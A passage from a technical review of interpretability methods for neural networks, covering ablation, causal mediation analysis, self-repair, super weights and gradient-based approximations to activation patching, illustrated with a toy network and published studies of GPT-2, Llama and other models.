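Melander and colleagues estimate contributions with Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients and doesn't force any filter to a new value. They call a contribution a direct causal measure, but their causal evidence comes from ablations. For the class "black widow", a spider, removing 2% of the filters, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected others. Keeping only the chosen filters left a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, contribution modes were more reliable than activation modes for identifying the necessary filters.

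The researchers matched modes to classes using the same set of images from which they drew the test images, so the measured effects may be somewhat inflated. The comparison with activation modes is fairer because both kinds of mode had this advantage. The researchers also built the modes from positive contributions only, which leaves out the filters that lower the logit. Ablation worked less well in a vision transformer than in the convolutional networks.

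They also applied CODEC to models of the retina. These are three-layer networks that predict the responses of 4 to 17 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The output they explained was surprisal, −log₂ P(x), which measures how unusual the cells' combined response x is. Different combinations of modes drove the same model cell at different times, and the visual pattern the cell was most sensitive to changed with the combination. Because the model's units correlate with recordings from real retinal neurons, this result in the model suggests hypotheses about the retina, but the researchers have not yet tested them in experiments on the retina itself.

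### Neurons that regulate confidence

In language models, some neurons strongly affect how confident a prediction is but rarely change which token the model ranks as most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how one type, the entropy neuron, works. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

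Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by its standard deviation. Entropy neurons add to the stream mainly in directions that the final weights map to almost zero, so they have little direct effect on any logit. But they increase the standard deviation, and dividing by a larger number shrinks all the logits. If a neuron doubles the standard deviation, logits of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0. If these are the only two tokens, the first one's probability falls from 0.982 to 0.881, but it is still the more likely token.

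Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons, one at a time, and calculated the average absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the ablations with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. This made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it reduced the effects of the entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. Most of the entropy neurons' influence therefore passes through the divisor, and a method that only adds up each neuron's direct contribution to the logits would miss it.

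The choice of output metric matters here, as it did for AlexNet. In LLaMA2 7B, a larger language model, ablating entropy neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the top token. If researchers had measured only accuracy, they would have concluded that these neurons do almost nothing.

Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small seems to hedge the model's predictions. Researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which it can predict with high confidence by copying. When they prevented the neuron's activation during the repeat from rising above its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

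The study also identified token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Both types can change the probability of a correct answer on almost any subject, so an effect on a question about Paris would not show that the neuron stores anything about Paris.

### A single weight that ruins a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case by setting individual weights to zero. Zeroing a weight removes one connection, and the receiving unit still computes with its other inputs. Llama-7B has about 7 billion weights, but removing just one in an early feedforward layer, which they call a super weight, left the model unable to produce sensible text.

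| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that assigned equal probability to 1,211 possible tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 1,211.

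The weight amplifies an already large activation into an enormous one, which skip connections carry through the rest of the model. This "super activation" has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues restored it after removing the weight and estimated that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That estimate may be too high, because on two of the seven tasks the restored model's accuracy matches the original's to two decimal places, which is odd given the restored model's perplexity of 721. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%.

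Removing the super weight from Llama-7B harms predictions of all kinds, but a test on a single prompt could hide this. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. A researcher who used only this prompt might conclude that the weight stores opposites. Over 500 other prompts, however, removing it roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

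A part can therefore be essential to a behaviour without carrying any information specific to it. The super activation is the same on every prompt, so zero ablation would do great damage, while resampling it from another prompt would do none. Comparing the two ablations can reveal such a part, and so can measuring the damage to unrelated behaviours. Removing Bau's 20 ski-resort filters barely affected overall accuracy, which is much better evidence that they carry something specific to ski resorts.

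Later work has traced similar effects in other models. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, link tokens with unusually large internal values to the input direction that certain parts of the network amplify most. Mixture-of-experts models divide some layers into many subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small set of experts that are pivotal to the model's computation.

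In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer predict ordinary text can evidently still choose among four fixed answers.

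In five further models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the type of layer where super weights occur, with almost no effect. They take this as evidence that some language models have no super weights. This evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activations, not by size, and Subramanian and colleagues did not look for these spikes in the five models. The experiment does show that a weight's size is not a reliable guide to its causal effect.

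They also tested whether important weights are good ones to train. Starting from OLMo-1B, which answered 60.65% of the science questions correctly, they trained 4,096 weights that they classed as super weights and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy fell to 26.3%, close to guessing. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.18%, although they ran this control only once. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so almost all of the 4,096 were probably large weights whose individual effects nobody had measured.

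## Direct effects, indirect effects and self-repair

Ablating a component measures its total effect, which includes how later components respond. This is why zeroing h1 in the coin network has a total effect of zero, even though h1 normally supplies the whole output. Causal mediation analysis splits a total effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not.

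### Two routes to the output

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. The answer is the natural direct effect, which is the effect of giving each patient the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The amount of aspirin varies naturally from patient to patient in both definitions. If everyone took the same fixed dose, the result would be a controlled direct effect.

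Let x* be the reference value of the cause and x its new value. Y(x, Z(x*)) is the outcome when the cause is x but the mediator Z has the value it would have under x*. Then

total effect = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

direct effect = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)].

In a network, the experimenter can measure the last two directly by recording the mediator's value in one run and inserting it into another, which isn't possible in a drug trial. The table shows this for zeroing h1 in the coin network, with h2 as the mediator.

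| Effect of zeroing h1 | h1 as y receives it | h2 | Mean output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | x | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Total | 0 | x | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Indirect, through h2 | x | x | 1 | +0.5 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because y is the sum of h1 and h2. Pearl proves that, more generally, the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the earlier example y = xz, where z copies x, raising x from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. The reverse change, from 1 to 0, has an indirect effect of −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effects, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

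Statisticians call the direct effect either "pure" or "natural". James Robins and Sander Greenland used "pure" in 1992, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl kept their definition but changed the name.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models, mainly several sizes of GPT-2, to study which neurons and attention heads carry gender bias.

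"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measures how neurons affect the pronoun a model predicts. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. A neuron's indirect effect is the proportional change when the prompt keeps the word "nurse" but the neuron is given the activation it has for "man". The direct effect is the proportional change when the word is replaced but the neuron is held at its activation for "nurse". The paper averages these effects over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

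The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model that resolves "she" to the nurse is likely to continue with "was caring", while one that resolves it to the farmer is more likely to continue with "was screaming". The intervention changed "she" to "he".

For the profession prompts, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 Small but only 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. An average of ratios can depend heavily on a few prompts with a very low starting ratio, but Vig and colleagues report that their findings also held with other measures of bias.

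The indirect effects were concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as large an effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. The most influential neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. But the researchers chose heads because they increased the effect, and many of the remaining heads reduced it. Suppose ten heads add 1 in total, while the others add 0.5 and subtract 0.5. The ten then match the effect of the whole set, even though the others also have substantial effects.

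The sum of the individual heads' effects differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing all the heads together. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model.

### Why the two directions of patching disagree

This near-additivity does not hold for every task. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that it depends partly on the choice of prompts. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one, and M(a) a component's activation on the clean prompt. Denoising measures

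Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

which is Pearl's indirect effect with the corrupted prompt as the reference. Noising measures Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). This equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt. With a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0, the interaction for h1 in the coin network is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which is why this unit has an effect under denoising but not under noising.

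Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the correct name, had the largest denoising effect of any head on the logit difference, at 2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth among the heads.

Denoising misses other heads, including most of the nine that help detect which name appears twice. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads, while denoising ranked only one of them that high. Restoring the clean activation of one such head does little by itself if the heads it normally works with are still processing a corrupted prompt. A study that uses only noising or only denoising will therefore miss a predictable group of heads.

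The interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the later computation is linear over the relevant range. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that Vig and colleagues saw so little interaction in attention heads because the prompts in that study differed by one pronoun. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the rankings from the two directions had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. The correlation was 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had no repeated name, and 0.15 for the same comparison in GPT-2 Medium.

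Using very similar prompts makes the two directions agree, but it can also hide components. With the swapped names, noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, out of the top 26. The usual test networks don't reveal the problem either. In 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs, so a patching method can do well on these networks without handling interactions.

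### Following a single path

An indirect effect through one head includes every route from that head to the output. Pearl also defines path-specific effects, which isolate a chosen route. Each function receives the changed values along the chosen arrows and the values from the reference run along all other arrows.

Path patching measures effects along specific paths in a network. To measure how head A affects the output through a later head B, the experimenter records A's output on the corrupted prompt, recomputes B as if only B had received it, and inserts B's new output into the clean run, where everything else still receives A's clean output. If the logit difference falls, the connection from A to B matters for the task.

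This gives more detail than ablating A, but there are many paths to test. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If a path can pass through one head or none in each of the 12 layers, there are 13^12 possible paths, or about 23 trillion. So researchers usually start at the output and work backwards along the strongest connections.

Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the IOI circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The circuit contains 26 heads, including heads that detect the repeated name, heads that pass on this information, and name mover heads that copy the other name to the output. When the researchers removed the name movers as a group, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

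Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This experiment is the best evidence that the backups' response protects the answer, because it removes the response but keeps the backups' normal contribution.

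However, the label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with those from a prompt with no repeated name. One backup's effect then rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another changed from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three of the backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they look more like extra name movers than reserves.

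Ablating more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model choose the correct name when the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. A single number for the importance of these heads would be wrong in one of the two situations.

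### Self-repair in language models

The IOI heads are one example of self-repair, in which later components change their activity and make up for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues observed it between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. It puzzled them because it protects a model against damage that never occurs in normal use, and so looks like a waste of parameters.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

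self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on up to a million tokens and in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

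One is LayerNorm, through which entropy neurons also act. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, a head in the last layer changes the logit by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no later component has responded.

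For one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. This rose to 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Averaged over many layers and models, LayerNorm offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this estimate rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

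The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, though. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

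In the coin network, h2 is inactive until h1 fails, whereas in anti-erasure the erasing neuron is already active and merely stops opposing the head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works by such a loss of opposition. They had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

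Instead of deleting the core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their activations along a scale. At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1, it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. They found that the contribution E of a later neuron or other small component roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

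A negative γ means that the component's contribution to the verdict grows as the core signal weakens. Of 81 components downstream of a core neuron, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. One neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1, against the correct verdict, to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ explained 65% to 91% of the variance in results at intermediate values, depending on the model.

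The negative contributions measured before any intervention are better evidence than the straight line that a component was already opposing the core. A backup that does nothing in the undisturbed network can also produce a straight line with a negative slope. In the coin network with x = 1, the same scale sets h1 to (1 + λ)/2, so the backup h2 is 1 − h1 = 0.5 − 0.5λ. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task in these models, and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on IOI followed the same pattern.

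LayerNorm explained much less of the response in these experiments, at most 4.5% in the components tested. Similarly, when Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's divisors at their normal values, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their increased effect. The 30% figure from ordinary text therefore doesn't apply to every task.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair outside language models, in models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping, repeating or swapping layers often caused an immediate drop in performance, followed by a recovery in later layers. In one of these models, TabPFN 2.5, changes to the early layers usually caused lasting damage.

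There is also some evidence that certain behaviours have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for telling living from non-living things, searched for a replacement, and found no strong one in four models. The search used EAP-IG, a gradient-based score. Gong and colleagues found that this score ranked the known IOI backups only slightly better than chance when computed on the intact model, so the search could have missed a diffuse or dormant backup.

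Rushing and Nanda think ablation can help find circuits despite self-repair. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out after partial compensation. The risk of missing a component is greater for those near the threshold and for narrow tasks, where the compensation can be complete.

### Causes that escape one-at-a-time tests

Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces such failures to the reasoning behind ablation. The usual test counts a component as a cause if the output would have been different without it. When two components are each sufficient for the output, neither passes this test. In the coin network, zeroing h1 or h2 alone changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers the mean output by 0.5. A search that discards every unit that has no effect when zeroed alone would discard both and leave nothing to explain the output.

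Mueller also points out that causal dependence is not transitive. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Suppose unit a is 0 or 1, unit b = 1 + a, and the output is 1 if b is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing a changes b, and forcing b to 0 changes the output. But a can only move b between 1 and 2, so changing a never changes the output. If we draw a diagram by testing each pair of neighbouring components separately, it may contain a path from a to the output even though a has no effect on it.

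One remedy for redundancy is to ablate components together. This is easy if the researcher already suspects a group, as with the name movers. Otherwise, there are quickly too many combinations to test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 2 × 10^43 sets of all sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, which rules out exact answers for large models.

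Shapley values summarise all the combinations in one number per component. In the coin network, zeroing h1 first changes the mean output by 0, and then zeroing h2 changes it by −0.5. In the other order, zeroing h2 changes it by 0 and then zeroing h1 changes it by −0.5. Each unit's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders, −0.25, and the two values add up to the joint effect of −0.5.

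Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied this idea to networks in 2020 under the name Neuron Shapley. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of removed components. Averaging over randomly chosen removal orders takes less computation, but it still requires a new measurement after every removal. One complete order takes 144 measurements for the heads of GPT-2 Small, or 36,864 for the neurons in its feedforward layers. Each measurement also has to cover a whole set of inputs.

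Equal shares can also mislead, since the units h1 and h2 receive the same Shapley value even though only h1 contributes to the output in normal use. The value is better suited to estimating how much the network could lose if parts fail in various combinations than to identifying which parts produced the output in an ordinary run.

Gong and colleagues offer a less compute-intensive method for finding backups. The researcher chooses a primary set of components, measures the effect of ablating every other component twice, once with the primary set working and once with it removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows. With h1 as the primary set, ablating h2 changes the mean output by 0 when h1 is working and by −0.5 when h1 is removed. In GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set and the other 141 heads as candidates, the procedure takes 284 evaluations.

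The method ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed on the intact model. The result depended on which three heads Gong and colleagues removed. When they removed other sets of three that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

In eight other models, adding the heads selected by the method to circuits for repeating text made the circuits more complete than adding random heads. In five of the eight, the selected heads also did better than the next heads of the same type, which is a stronger comparison. The method is a much weaker guide to individual heads outside the documented IOI backups. Over twelve tests, its ranking agreed only slightly with a separate measure of how much each head repaired, averaging 0.12 where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method also requires someone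 to identify the primary set first, and finding backups for the backups would require another round.

Patching in both directions doesn't require a primary set and takes only one additional patched run per component and prompt pair. A large gap between the two results suggests that the component's effect depends on other components, but doesn't identify them.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation result describes the effect of that particular ablation and does not establish a unique location for a behaviour. A dispute about factual knowledge depends on the same distinction.

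Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of denoising called causal tracing to develop their 2022 account of where a model retrieves facts. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, restored one clean activation at a time, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. This recovery is an indirect effect relative to the corrupted prompt. Because the effects peaked in the middle feedforward layers, they developed a method for changing a fact by editing the weights of one such layer. They took the method's success as support for their account.

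*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues, tested whether editing works best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, as it should if tracing shows where a model stores a fact. Tracing effects were almost no help in choosing a layer to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing effects were small. In one of several variants of the editing task, tracing effects had some relation to success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

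The coin network shows how this can happen. Suppose we want to edit it so that the output is always 0. With a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0, restoring h1 brings back the full output, while restoring h3 does nothing, so h1 has the largest tracing effect. But if we change the weight from x to h1 from 1 to 0, h2 takes over and the output is still x. The edit works if we instead change the outgoing weight of h3 from 0 to −1, which makes the output x − x = 0 on both inputs.

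Tracing finds activations that are sufficient to restore an existing answer, whereas an edit can use information that the network carries but doesn't otherwise use. The finding of Hase and colleagues therefore undermines the use of a successful edit as evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer, but it doesn't show that the tracing measurements were wrong. Tracing has its own problems, since Zhang and Nanda found that its peaks depend on the kind of corruption and the output metric. Anyone who wants to know where to edit a model should directly compare edits at several layers, including their effects on facts that should stay the same.

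## Gradient shortcuts and sampling error

Measuring an effect exactly takes one extra run of the network for every component and every input. With a million units and 1,000 prompts, that is a billion runs, which would take more than eleven days at 1,000 runs a second. Treating the same unit at each token position as a separate component raises the count further. Counting this way, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (*AtP*).

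Researchers save computation by estimating effects from gradients and by using fewer prompts. Estimating from gradients introduces an approximation error, which using more prompts does not reduce. Using fewer prompts increases the sampling error.

### A straight-line estimate

Let L be the output metric, a a component's activation on the original input, and a′ the activation that will replace it. If L changed along a straight line, its slope at a would be enough to predict the result of the patch:

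L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor estimate, simpler than the second-order one that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for inputs. One forward pass records a and another records a′. A backward pass, which computes gradients as in training, then gives the slopes for all components at once. For 1,000 prompts, this takes 3,000 passes instead of a billion.

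In the coin network, attribution patching can miss the total effect of h1. Because h1 copies x, the ReLU in h2 = ReLU(x − h1) receives exactly 0 on both inputs, which is where its corner lies. If we take the slope there as 0, the gradient of y = h1 + h2 with respect to h1 is 1. The estimated effect of zeroing h1 is then −1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0, a mean of −0.5. The true total effect is 0, because h2 becomes equal to x and y doesn't change. The estimate equals the direct effect instead, because the slope at the natural activation doesn't reflect a backup that is still inactive.

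### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues describe two common ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, where the slope is close to zero at a but much larger between a and a′. This can happen in an attention head, which scores tokens by comparing the current token's query with their keys, then uses softmax to turn the scores into attention weights. Suppose a token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and its score s is 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The patch lowers the weight from 0.9997 to 0.5, a change of −0.50. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.00034, and multiplying it by the change in score, −8, gives an estimate of −0.003.

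An estimate can also have a large relative error when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total effect is 0.10. An estimate that overstates only the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Underestimates are hard to catch. Researchers usually follow up with exact patching on only the top-ranked components, which exposes overestimated effects but leaves the components ranked near the bottom untested.

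The corrected method, AtP*, addresses each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax with the patched activation and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example above, this gives the correct change of −0.50. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

To reduce cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect of −0.90. The estimate is 1.00 when that layer is blocked, 0 when the component's own layer is blocked, and 0.01 when any of the other ten is blocked. The method divides the sum by 11, giving a score of 0.10. The match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component no longer falls to the bottom of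 the ranking.

These scores are useful for ranking, but they are not estimates of the ACE. Even without the correction for cancellation, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging. A unit whose effects cancel across prompts can therefore score highly even if its ACE is zero. Averaging the signed estimates instead would estimate the ACE.

### Slopes along a path

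Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply the idea behind Integrated Gradients to connections between components. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single slope with an average of slopes at several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) · Σ g(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), with k running from 1 to m.

Here z and z′ are the numbers that encode the clean and corrupted prompts, a and a′ are the activations the connection carries on those prompts, and g is the gradient of L at the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 steps. If the attention score changes linearly between 0 and 8, five steps give an estimate of −0.30 and 100 steps give −0.49, while the true value is −0.50.

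EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the metric. At the clean input, the divergence from the network's normal output is zero, its minimum, so its slope is also zero and plain attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. The slope is not zero at the intermediate points that EAP-IG uses.

Another version keeps the input fixed and moves the activations of one layer at a time. It multiplies the compute by the number of layers, but it is the version that works in the coin network. Suppose the clean input is x = 1 and the corrupted input is x = 0. When the whole input moves, h1 still copies x at every step, so h2 never switches on. When only h1 moves, h2 rises as h1 falls, and the average slope is 0. A path through the inputs may therefore never activate a dormant backup, which may help to explain why EAP-IG did so poorly at finding the IOI backups.

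*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which takes as little compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining predictions. It treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including LayerNorm's divisor and the attention weights. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input v by a factor Φ(v) between 0 and 1. Relevance patching holds this factor fixed too, so it uses Φ(v) in place of GELU's slope. At v = −0.75, the slope is almost zero (0.0008), while Φ(v) is 0.227. If a patch raises v from −0.75 to 1, GELU's output rises by 1.01. Attribution patching predicts a rise of 0.001, and relevance patching predicts 0.40, which is closer but still far too low.

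The table shows the methods' results on two patches, one of h1 in the coin network and one of the saturated attention score. The path methods use many small steps.

| Method | Effect of patching h1 on y | Effect of patching the score on the attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0 | −0.50 |
| Attribution patching | −1 | −0.003 |
| Recomputed softmax | does not apply | −0.50 |
| Path through the inputs | −1 | −0.50 |
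| Path through the activation | 0 | −0.50 |
| Relevance patching | −1 | 0 |

The last zero follows from treating attention weights as constants. A component that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends therefore has an estimated effect of zero.

### Agreement with exact patching

Kramár and colleagues tested their methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in random groups, and AtP* did better still. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. The correction for cancellation helped less over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For neurons measured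 over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching.

They judged only the ranking, not how close the estimated effects were to the true sizes. Hanna and colleagues did examine the sizes, scoring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small on six tasks. The correlation between EAP-IG and exact patching was above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than for the plain gradient score, edge attribution patching (EAP). But a correlation can be high even if every estimate is three times too large. EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP came closer to the exact ranking over all connections, and EAP-IG picked out more of the right connections only among roughly the top 50.

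Those few connections matter a lot for circuits. On a task where the model has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", EAP's circuits had none of the model's ability until they contained 1,000 connections, because EAP had undervalued the essential connection from the input to the first feedforward layer. On IOI, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when the methods scored connections by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 80%.

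Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the outputs of feedforward layers in GPT-2 Large, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, while attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, perhaps because relevance patching ignores effects on where later heads attend. These correlations come from a single task, and researchers using the method have to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

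### Ranking the methods in MIB

The fullest comparison is in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. Each method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of various sizes from the top-ranked connections. It then patches everything outside each circuit and measures how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 1, so a score of 0 is perfect. The last column is from a small model trained to contain a known circuit. It shows the probability that a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better, and random ranking would score 0.5.

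| Method | Cost grows with | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | number of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
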